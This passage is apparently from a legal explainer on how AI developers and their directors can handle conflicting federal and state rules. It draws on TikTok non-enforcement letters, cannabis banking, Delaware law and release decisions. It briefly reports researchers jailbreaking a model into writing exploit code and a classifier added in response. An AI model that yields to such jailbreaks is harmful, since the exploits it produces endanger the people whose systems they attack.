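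*Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that ten companies received letters and that the wording varied. On April 5, Apple and Google received a new release of claims that ran to June 19. In a letter to Oracle that day, the department said Oracle had broken no law but did not give up any claims. Microsoft got a similar letter that day and a stronger one three days later, in which the department gave up claims only for the period before April 5. In a March letter to Digital Realty, which runs data centers, the department gave up its claims against Amazon, apparently because someone had copied the sentence from Amazon's letter.

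### Would the letters hold up?

The letters rest on two legal arguments. One is that the ban should not be read to interfere with the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that this would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers when they are inconvenient. The argument is weak because Congress set its own conditions for delaying the ban and the president had not met them.

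The letters' other argument is stronger. The attorney general controls the government's lawsuits and can settle them, and a settlement normally binds later attorneys general. But the companies gave nothing in return for these releases. A release of claims over past conduct resembles a settlement, but these releases also covered future conduct, and giving up those claims in advance comes close to suspending the statute.

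Rozenshtein, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), concludes that the promise "offers minimal security". He argues that courts rarely treat such promises as binding, and that large companies with expert lawyers should find it harder to claim they relied on one. The companies' best reply is that only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and she told them in writing that they were not breaking it. A judge might well think it unfair for the same department to demand billions of dollars for conduct it had approved. This argument is stronger for Apple and Google than for Oracle, which resumed hosting before anyone in office had promised anything.

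A company can also escape a penalty while breaking the law. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* argues that the companies' confidence that nobody would prosecute them was irrelevant to whether they were complying.

### What exposure remains

On January 22, 2026, a day before the last pause ended, TikTok moved its American business into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together own 45 percent of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture. President Trump had already determined that the deal met the statute's conditions.

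If that determination stands, the ban no longer applies to TikTok, but the sale did not erase liability for the year before it. The federal government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so its deadline would be January 2030 for hosting in January 2025 and January 2031 for hosting in January 2026. Both dates fall after the next president takes office in January 2029. Any penalty would probably be far below the maximum, because the statute sets no minimum and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

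The determination is also being challenged in court. Two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta sued the president and the attorney general in the D.C. Circuit in March 2026, and a former ByteDance employee later joined them. They argue that the pauses were illegal and that the algorithm license breaks the statute's ban on any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm. They want the court to order the attorney general to investigate violations. Axios' *TikTok lawsuit* (2026) called the case a long shot and noted that Alphabet, in which one plaintiff owns shares, could itself owe large penalties for keeping TikTok in its store.

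The government argues that the plaintiffs sued too late and that shareholders cannot sue over a fall in the value of their stock. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), in July the court left those objections to the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still open in November. The Supreme Court has made it difficult to bring suits that challenge the government's failure to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

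### Banks that serve cannabis businesses

Banks have dealt with a similar promise for more than a decade. Many states license cannabis shops, but selling cannabis outside narrow federal exceptions is a federal crime, so a bank that takes a shop's deposits risks prosecution for money laundering. In August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memo that listed eight priorities, such as stopping sales to minors and preventing revenue from going to gangs. He suggested that they generally leave other cases to states with strong regulation, but stated that the memo gave nobody a legal defense.

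In February 2014 the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, told banks how to serve marijuana businesses while meeting their duty to report suspicious transactions. A bank must investigate the customer and file one of three reports. It files a "marijuana limited" report if the customer appears to respect the Justice Department's priorities and state law, a "marijuana priority" report if the customer may not, and a "marijuana termination" report if the bank is closing the account. A bank that follows the guidance therefore gives the government a written record of its own dealings in money from a federal crime.

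Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the Cole memo on January 4, 2018, three days after California's recreational shops opened. The Treasury left its guidance in place, and no wave of prosecutions followed. The number of banks and credit unions reporting cannabis customers rose from about 400 in early 2018 to more than 700 by late 2019. Recent Treasury counts are around 800, or fewer than one in ten of the country's banks and credit unions. So the promise mattered less than what the government did, but most institutions still found the risk too high.

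A spending limit set by Congress gives firmer protection than a memo. Since December 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants who had strictly followed those laws could use the limit to block their prosecution. But the court warned that Congress could restore the money at any time, and that prosecutors, who have five years to bring a case, could then charge past conduct.

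Recreational cannabis sales remained illegal under federal law in 2026. President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to speed up moving cannabis to a less restricted category of drug, but that change alone would not legalize recreational shops. The House has several times passed a bill to protect banks that serve these shops, but Congress does not appear to have enacted it as of early December 2026.

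### When relying on official advice is a defense

In the early 1950s, an Ohio commission investigating communism told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. In fact, an Ohio statute had removed that right by giving witnesses immunity from prosecution, and the state convicted them of contempt for not answering. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed most of the convictions, comparing them to entrapment.

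The Court extended the principle in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965). The Reverend B. Elton Cox led about 2,000 students to a courthouse in Baton Rouge to protest, and the police chief told them to stay across the street. They did, but the state still convicted Cox of picketing "near" a courthouse. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the police had in effect told him that the other side of the street was not "near". It added that the police had no power to grant a "waiver of law", so the chief could interpret a vague word but could not have allowed a protest on the courthouse steps.

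Companies can use this defense too. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court let a company accused of polluting a river argue that the Army's regulations had misled it into thinking the law covered only waste that blocked ships.

The TikTok letters fit *Cox* poorly. An app store that offers TikTok is plainly distributing it, so the attorney general was not clarifying a vague word. The related principle of fair notice has the same limit, because it only stops the government from punishing conduct that the law did not clearly prohibit. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), broadcasters escaped sanctions because the agency had tightened its indecency policy after their programs aired. Apple and Google, by contrast, understood that the ban applied to them, since they removed the app on the day it began.

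The defense also generally requires that the advice come from the government that later brings the case. A Colorado license is no defense to a federal cannabis charge. Official tolerance also doesn't stop private lawsuits where a statute allows them. In *Safe Streets Alliance v. Hickenlooper* (2017), a federal appeals court let a couple sue the cannabis grower next door under federal racketeering law, even though the state had licensed the grower and federal prosecutors had not prosecuted it. A jury sided with the grower in 2018.

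### When federal officials call a state law invalid

Suppose the Justice Department's AI task force tells the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples in a letter that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are unconstitutional. The developer stops filing incident reports, and in March 2027 it withholds one from each state. Each state's attorney general sues for up to $1 million.

The letter would be almost useless as a defense. Federal officials do not enforce either act, and neither California nor New York made any promise. *Raley* would not apply, because the advice came from a different government. A judge might treat the letter as evidence of good faith and reduce the penalty, but would not have much sympathy for a company that could have filed a short report for almost nothing.

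The developer could make better use of the letter by asking the department to sue the states or support the developer's own lawsuit, as it did for xAI in Colorado. The developer should keep filing until a court rules.

### When a state attorney general pauses enforcement

A company can rely more on a promise from a state attorney general, because that official decides whether to sue. Suppose New York's attorney general announces in January 2027 that the office will bring no cases over late incident reports until July, while the state finishes its reporting system. A developer could reasonably take a few extra days to file.

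Filing nothing would be unwise. The announcement covers late reports, not missing ones, and a new attorney general might read it narrowly. It also has no effect in California, where the 15-day deadline still applies. If the company fired a safety employee in San Francisco for complaining about the missing reports, the employee could sue under SB 53 regardless of what either attorney general had promised. Customers whose contracts require the company to obey all applicable laws could claim a breach, and shareholders could question its directors.

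Courts rarely force a state to keep an informal promise. In *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), the California Supreme Court said that a government may be bound by its earlier conduct when the injustice of letting it change course outweighs the harm to public policy. A company that skipped a safety report because of such a promise would struggle to meet that test. Colorado's pause on its law about automated decisions is safer to rely on because it is part of a court order.

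### Which assurances are worth most

The table ranks assurances from weakest to strongest, according to how hard it would be for a later official to disown them.

| Assurance | Example | How it can end | Protection for past conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement or post | Trump's call, before he took office, to restore TikTok | The speaker changes course | Almost none |
| Memo to prosecutors | The 2013 cannabis memo | Any successor withdraws it | Little |
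| Executive order | The TikTok pauses | Any president revokes it | Little |
| Letter saying that a company broke no law | Oracle's letter of April 2025 | A successor disagrees | Some, as evidence of good faith |
| Letter giving up claims | Apple's and Google's letters | A court finds that the official lacked the power | Possibly strong, but untested |
| Published interpretation of an unclear law | The Army's river regulations | The agency revises it, usually for the future only | Good, if relying on it was reasonable |
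| Signed settlement | An agency drops a case in return for changes | It expires or a party breaks it | Strong against the government that signed |
| Court-approved agreement | The Colorado pause | The court changes it or its term ends | Strongest, because a court can punish a breach |

Even a court-approved agreement normally leaves other governments and private plaintiffs free to sue. A company can ask for a stronger assurance than the one it is offered, as Apple and Google did during the 25 days TikTok was missing from their stores. It should check that the document names the company, covers the relevant dates and conduct, and waives claims instead of describing current policy. If the official refuses to put the promise in writing, the company should assume the official's successor will not honor it.

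## May directors choose to break one law in order to keep another?

Directors may not break a valid law to save the company money. Under Delaware law, those who do so knowingly can be personally liable to the company. No Delaware court appears to have decided what directors owe when every option breaks some law. But liability in Delaware depends largely on what directors knew and intended, so directors who honestly look for a lawful course should not be personally liable, even if the company pays a penalty.

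The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever the company operates. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's operating company, and the examples below assume that the San Francisco developer is too.

### Lawbreaking for profit

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders accused the directors and the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of putting production ahead of safety law. In 2008 Massey had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two miners. Blankenship still said publicly that it was silly to think regulators knew more about mine safety than he did.

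Strine (2011) wrote in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The state lets people form corporations only for lawful business, so a director who knowingly makes a company seek profit by violating the law is disloyal to the company, even if the shareholders gain. Directors can lobby to change a law they dislike, but until it changes, they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

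Strine wrote this while refusing to block Massey's sale to a rival, so he held nobody liable. The Delaware Court of Chancery later dismissed the claims in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* because the shareholders had lost the right to pursue them when the sale went through. The rule itself is secure because Delaware's highest court had said in a 2006 case about Disney that a director who intends to violate the law acts in bad faith.

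Courts normally accept a board's honest and informed business decisions, but not decisions to knowingly break the law. A company's charter also cannot excuse directors from paying damages for such decisions.

### The duty to watch for violations

Directors can also be liable for violations they did not choose. *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (Pollman, 2019) traces this liability to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that paid $250 million to resolve claims over its business practices, including payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Under later decisions, directors are liable if they knowingly fail to set up any such system, or set one up and then consciously ignore it.

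In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The company made only ice cream, yet the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A developer that sells only AI models is in a similar position. If its board never asks whether staff are filing the incident reports that California requires, shareholders could argue that the board has ignored the company's central legal risk.

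Few such claims succeed. The Caremark judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Pollman found that almost none had led to liability at trial. Such claims can still produce large settlements. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

### Relying on lawyers

A Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from officers, employees or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's competence, and the company must have chosen any outside expert with reasonable care.

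If an experienced constitutional lawyer tells the San Francisco developer's board that federal law preempts a state reporting rule, and the board believes it, the directors have a strong defense even if a court later disagrees. Their defense is much weaker if the lawyer says only that the state is unlikely to sue, because the lawyer has predicted the consequences of a violation without advising that the conduct is legal. An official's promise not to enforce a law has the same limit. Directors also cannot safely rely on one lawyer's opinion if nine others disagree.

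The statute protects directors but not the company, so the state could still collect its penalty from a developer whose board had followed careful but mistaken advice.

### When every option breaks a law

Some dilemmas disappear once the board knows which law prevails. If federal secrecy law forbids a disclosure that a state demands, the state's demand has no effect, so the directors break no valid law by staying silent.

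The harder case is a conflict between two governments of equal rank, as when an American court demands European users' chats and European privacy law forbids the transfer. If neither government compromises, the company will break one government's law whatever the board decides.

*Massey* probably does not condemn directors who break one law to keep another. Strine objected to people who seek profit by breaking the law, and he said that directors whose honest efforts at compliance fail are not liable. The literal wording of the Disney decision is less favorable to them, because a board that chooses which law to break does intend a violation. *Shareholder Police Power* (Uebler, 2008) proposes a sensible rule, under which a knowing violation would create a presumption of bad faith that directors could rebut. They could do so by showing that they took advice in both countries, asked both authorities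 for relief and disclosed as little as possible.

With no lawful option left, the board would still have to choose, and it could legitimately consider the penalties. They give some indication of how seriously each government takes its rule. But the directors should also consider who would be hurt, since exposing users' private conversations can do serious harm even if the fine is small.

### Is a fine a price?

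The lawyers Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel would let directors compare costs much more often. In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), they argued that the penalty for breaking an economic regulation measures how much Congress wants companies to sacrifice to obey it. They concluded that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules" when that is profitable, though they did not extend this to laws against violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. Moon (2026), in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, quotes their conclusion as a notable exception to the usual view.

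The argument is somewhat persuasive for minor rules. Few people think a delivery company betrays its shareholders when a driver double-parks and pays the ticket. A legislature that wanted to stop double-parking entirely could authorize police to impound the vans.

But a fine equals the harm only if the legislature sets it correctly and the state catches every violation. Williams (1998), in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that public regulation imposes obligations that a company cannot escape by paying a fine, the way it might escape a contract by paying damages.

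The American Law Institute took a similar position in section 2.01 of its *Principles of Corporate Governance*. A corporation must "act within the boundaries set by law" to the same extent as a person, whether or not doing so is profitable. Ryan's *Strange Bedfellows* (1991) explains the exceptions in the drafts. A company may plead necessity, disregard a law that has fallen into disuse, or openly break a law to test whether it is valid. It may treat liability as a price only in isolated cases where people widely understand it that way. Even a company policy of breaking the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit would be wrong.

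The Institute's argument is the better one when applied to AI safety laws. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which cannot plausibly be the value that California's legislature put on preventing mass casualties.

However, shareholders are poor enforcers of the rule. As Ryan points out, they have little reason to sue when lawbreaking is profitable. The Institute's draft would also let a court subtract the company's gains from the damages its directors owe.

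### The arithmetic of ignoring a law

Suppose a state's reporting rules would cost the San Francisco developer $2 million to obey. Ignoring them would lead to ten violations, each with a $1 million penalty. The developer's lawyers think there is a probability *q* that a court will strike the law down.

If the developer complies, it pays $2 million in either case. If it ignores the law, it pays nothing if the law falls and $10 million if the law survives. Its expected cost, in millions of dollars, is therefore 10 × (1 − *q*). Ignoring the law is cheaper when

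10 × (1 − *q*) < 2, which means *q* > 0.8.

Whether compliance costs less than the expected penalty depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose compliance costs $2 million and the penalty is $10 million. If the law has a 90 percent chance of being invalidated, the expected penalty is $1 million, and compliance costs more. If the chance is 70 percent, the expected penalty is $3 million, and compliance costs less.

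| Assumption | Total penalty if the law survives | Ignoring the law is cheaper if the chance that it falls exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten penalties of $1 million | $10 million | 80 percent |
| The same, but the state has only a 50 percent chance of discovering the violations | $5 million on average | 60 percent |
| New York's maximum: $1 million, then nine penalties of $3 million | $28 million | About 93 percent |
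| A judge imposes a tenth of the California maximum | $1 million | Any chance, even zero |

In the last row, the developer saves money by breaking a law that is certain to survive. Following the calculation would mean ignoring almost any modestly enforced rule, which is a good reason not to treat it as a guide to what directors may do.

Even as an estimate of cost, the calculation is incomplete. It leaves out the directors' personal liability, suits by employees whom the company punished for objecting, and claims by customers whose contracts require the developer to obey the law. Writing the calculation down can also increase the fine. A board memo that recommends violation because the expected fine is $1 million is strong evidence that the directors acted knowingly, and a judge who read it would probably impose more than a tenth of the maximum.

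Whether the developer owes penalties also depends on how the law ceases to apply. If a court holds that the law was never valid, the penalties should disappear, but if Congress preempts it later, the developer may still owe penalties for earlier violations.

The most serious financial omission is a third option, complying and suing at once. If the $2 million is spread evenly over a year and a court blocks the law after three months, the developer has spent $500,000 plus legal fees. If the developer loses, it has spent the full $2 million plus legal fees but owes no penalty.

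Finally, the calculation includes only the company's money. If the missing reports would have warned officials that a model was helping people make a biological weapon, people outside the company would suffer nearly all the harm.

### The case for open refusal

Companies sometimes break the law for better reasons than saving money. In *Corporate Disobedience*, Pollman (2019) argues that companies have defied the law in both repugnant and useful ways, and that directors' duties are a poor tool for policing the difference. One example in Pollman's (2018) summary of the paper is a cereal maker that put health claims about fiber on its boxes. The company was Kellogg, which advertised in 1984 that fiber might reduce the risk of cancer, although federal rules did not permit such claims. Congress legalized approved health claims six years later.

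Pollman suggests asking whether the company broke the law openly or secretly, and whether it was trying to clarify or change the law or was only reacting to enforcement. In *Corporate Civil Disobedience*, Ripken (2024) goes further and argues that conscientious lawbreaking by companies can enrich democratic debate by adding dissenting voices.

The argument for breaking a law is strongest when obeying it would cause irreversible harm. Suppose the government ordered the San Francisco developer to supply a model without its safeguards against biological weapons, and every court refused to suspend the order. Directors who believed the model would help someone start a pandemic could reasonably think the decent choice was to refuse openly and accept punishment.

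The first argument against letting directors choose which law to break is that a large company can lobby, sue and buy advertising, so it needs disobedience less than a citizen who can do none of these. Its employees have to carry out a refusal they did not vote for, and its shareholders usually pay the fine. A company may also have an interest in attributing a profitable choice to conscience. When Charles Murray of the American Enterprise Institute urged companies to violate laws they considered "pointless, stupid or tyrannical", the Center for Progressive Reform's *Corporate Crime Is Not 'Civil Disobedience'* replied that he had misunderstood civil disobedience, in which people accept the legal consequences of breaking the law.

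Competition gives companies a more self-interested reason to break the law. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* calls it arguably unfair to expect a company to bear high compliance costs while its rivals break the law without being punished. A developer whose competitors skip incident reports has a fair complaint, but it should press the state to enforce the law against them. If it skips its own reports too, officials lose even more of the warnings they need.

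Under Delaware law, a good motive does not change the basic rule. Directors who refuse a valid order for reasons of conscience still intend to violate the law. Shareholders could sue them for the resulting losses, although a judge might feel more sympathy for them than for Blankenship. A director who cannot accept the company obeying the order can vote against it or resign.

### Refusing a contract, suing and defying an order

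People often call all three of these acts defiance, but only one of them normally breaks the law.

A company may generally refuse a contract. Anthropic broke no law when it rejected the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, and its directors needed only to judge reasonably that refusing served the company. There are exceptions. *Rogue Corporations* (Pace, 2020) gives the example of Dick's Sporting Goods, which stopped selling long guns to customers aged 18 to 20 and was then sued under a state law against age discrimination. A developer that blocked users by nationality to keep dangerous knowledge from hostile states could face a similar claim.

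Suing to overturn a law is also lawful, and a company can usually do it without breaking the law first. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a county-owned iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple publicly condemned the order but used the time the order allowed to ask the judge to cancel it. The government withdrew its demand in March after finding another way into the phone.

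A company that defies a binding court order can be held in contempt, even if the order is wrong. In 2008 Yahoo lost a secret challenge to government demands for its users' communications. After the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day, Yahoo complied while continuing its appeal, which it also lost. Directors who had chosen to defy the order and pay the fine would have struggled to defend that decision as loyal to the company.

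### Does it matter that a developer is a public benefit corporation?

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Courts rarely overturn the balance that informed and disinterested directors strike. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

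Public benefit status does not let directors break the law. A public benefit corporation must pursue lawful business, and its charter cannot excuse knowing violations. If its directors defied SB 53 because they thought secrecy was better for humanity, they would be as exposed to liability as the directors of an ordinary company.

Public benefit corporation status helps directors most with lawful choices that cost the company money. Directors of an ordinary company can refuse a lucrative military contract, but they should be able to link the refusal to shareholders' long-term interests, such as the company's reputation. Anthropic's directors can also say that they gave up the revenue to serve the company's public purpose.

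OpenAI has a stricter rule. When it restructured in October 2025, it committed to Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. If a missing incident report raised a safety issue, the directors could not weigh the $2 million cost of compliance against the expected fine.

Reincorporating in another state can change directors' legal exposure more than adopting a public purpose does. Moon argues that Nevada and the Cayman Islands have largely removed directors' duty to prevent lawbreaking and made it hard for shareholders to sue even over deliberate violations. Two of Elon Musk's companies, X and Neuralink, moved their incorporation from Delaware to Nevada in 2023 and 2024. Moon wants regulators to examine companies incorporated in such places more closely. If the San Francisco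 developer reincorporated in Nevada, its directors would have less to fear from shareholders, but California could still fine the company for every report it failed to file.

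## How should a developer set release and safety policy while a conflict lasts?

While a conflict lasts, a developer should usually comply with the disputed rule, challenge it and avoid steps it cannot undo. If its lawyers turn out to be wrong, the company may have spent money unnecessarily, but the public has lost little. Some conflicts call for a different course, such as applying the strictest rule everywhere, varying the product by place, following the federal government's position, or delaying or withdrawing the model.

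### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

This works when rules differ only in degree. If the San Francisco developer from the earlier examples reports every incident within 72 hours, it meets the usual deadlines in New York, Illinois and California with one procedure. A single procedure also saves money, because staff maintain one set of documents and don't have to work out which state's deadline applies.

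Following the strictest rule fails when two laws require opposite things, and sometimes it is unclear which rule is the strictest. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Claude with unusually heavy safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A privacy regulator would see quick deletion as the strict rule, while a security agency would want the logs kept. A company that promises to follow the strictest rule would still have to choose between them.

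Applying a strict rule everywhere burdens people outside the jurisdiction that passed it, who must live under a rule their own legislature never approved. The FTC's chair has also warned companies against applying a foreign government's demands to Americans. But if a court later strikes down the strict rule, the developer will have tested or reported more than it had to. That doesn't harm safety unless the rule made the developer remove a useful ability from a model, such as finding flaws in software.

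### Varying the product by place

A developer can vary by country anything it controls on its own servers. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but not elsewhere, and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Published weights are much harder to confine to particular countries. The license for Meta's Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, withholds the image-reading versions from EU residents and EU-based companies, but nothing except the license stops someone in Paris from copying the files.

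Rules based on nationality are even harder to follow. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind and suggested that developers assess whether they need nationality controls.

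Such controls would require checking the identity documents of a very large number of people. They could also create a new conflict with California's civil rights law, which forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status. The state law allows discrimination that federal law requires, so a developer could block foreign users while a valid federal order required it, but would have to unblock them when the order ended.

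Varying policy by place does the most damage to safety when a developer guesses wrong about where a law applies, because users there have had weaker protection than the law required. And if a model helps someone in a state without a safety law make a biological weapon, the victims could be anywhere. A developer can reasonably vary notices, paperwork and consumer features by place, but it should keep its safeguards against catastrophic misuse the same everywhere.

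### Following the federal position

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI followed a federal request to limit the release of its new models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on June 26 that the company would first offer them to a small group of trusted partners and tell the government who was participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not expected limits as strict as government approval of each customer and a cap of around 20 partners. The company said this process should not become "the long-term default". It released the models broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

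Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its choice as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's situation. A White House official agreed, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" for a release. The official cited Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory license. OpenAI might still have felt that it had little choice, because the government had just shut off a rival's best model.

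Agreeing to the request broke no state law, because no state required OpenAI to release the models on a particular day. A developer can generally follow the federal position when the federal government asks for more caution than the states do. Agreeing did delay OpenAI's broad sales by 13 days, and it kept the models from people who would have used them to defend computer systems.

The course fails when the federal position is that a state's rule should not exist. The law firm Manatt describes pausing California work in the hope of preemption as "wagering your company on litigation timelines," which often run for years while state penalties continue. A wrong guess also does more damage to safety here than under any other course, because a warning that a model escaped its controls is of very little use two years later.

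A developer may also struggle to learn the federal position. The administration finalized its testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments. Anthropic had let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A developer that joined the federal program without asking whether it could still share models abroad might have to give up a capable outside tester.

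### Complying under protest

Anthropic obeyed the export control order on the evening it arrived and published its objections the same day. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow jailbreak should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

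Anthropic then argued its case to the government instead of suing. The concern came from Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30. This account comes largely from Anthropic, and the government had not explained its concern in detail, so it is hard to say whether the evidence, the new classifier or something else led to that decision.

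Complying with a rule while challenging it works when compliance costs mainly money and somebody has the power to reconsider the rule. A company that intends to sue should do so early, as xAI's failed request for an injunction in Minnesota shows. The company pays for both compliance and lawyers, and a public fight can drive customers away. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

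When a developer complies with a rule while challenging it, no safety is lost if the challenge fails. But some rules cause harm as soon as the developer complies. If a rule requires it to publish weapon instructions or a trade secret, it cannot withdraw them after winning on appeal. Before publishing, it should ask for a stay or offer to file the material under seal.

### Delaying or withdrawing

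Delaying release makes sense when a developer has real doubts about a model's safety, or faces a true conflict that nobody has yet agreed to resolve. A short delay can be enough. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched it there a month later with added privacy controls.

Withdrawing a released model is much more disruptive, because people already depend on it. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors in a company worth nearly $1 trillion had to consider that the government could switch off its main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, thought foreign customers might turn to models made in their own countries. Chris Wysopal, cofounder of the security company Veracode, pointed out that defenders lost the tool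 along with attackers. The new classifier, introduced as the fix, also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

A developer that withdraws still has to keep any records that a court has ordered it to keep, and customers may bring claims for broken contracts. Withdrawal also works badly for published weights, because the company cannot recall them.

If the company withdraws a harmless model because it misread the law, users lose access to it with no benefit to anyone. Withdrawing a risky model also does little for the public if rivals offer the same capability. But if the model is dangerous in a way that rivals' models are not, delay is the only one of the five courses that prevents the harm rather than reporting it.

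Companies have a strong financial reason not to delay a release. If the San Francisco developer expects its new model to bring in $5 million a week, a two-week delay would cost it ten times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

### What developers' own policies say

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model. The act requires such plans to address ten topics, none of which is what the company will do when laws conflict.

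Some of the best-known exceptions that developers wrote into their safety frameworks before SB 53 concern competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the change in risk and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warns that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Neither exception covers a government order to skip a promised test.

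Meta and xAI made promises that a government order could force them to break. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 commits it to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" risk it cannot reduce. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a target of answering fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted material. If a federal customer demanded that either company depart from its framework, the company would need to know whether the framework or the demand came first. Because SB 53 penalizes departures from a published framework, it would be safer to write the answer into the framework beforehand. For example, the company could promise to disclose, as far as the law allows, that a binding order prevented a test.

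On June 10, 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*). On that view, state duties should continue until something comparable replaces them, which is also a sensible rule for a company's own conduct.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, discusses regulation as a business risk. In passages quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), the company says that the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burdens and slow its growth. It also says that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors receive. Such scrutiny is a real disadvantage of openness for a company deciding how much to reveal about a legal conflict.

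In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom dated August 11, 2025, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state law if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California had not yet enacted SB 53. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models for national security risks, and argued that federal testers have access to sensitive information and expertise that a state lacks. He gave no example of a California requirement that a developer couldn't meet without breaking federal or EU rules. He also didn't explain what should happen to a developer that signs an agreement and then breaks it.

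### A procedure for deciding

The following order puts the cheap steps first, since many conflicts disappear before anyone needs a court.

1. List every duty that affects the decision, with its source, its penalty and its date.
2. Test each pair for a true conflict by asking whether any single course of action would satisfy both.
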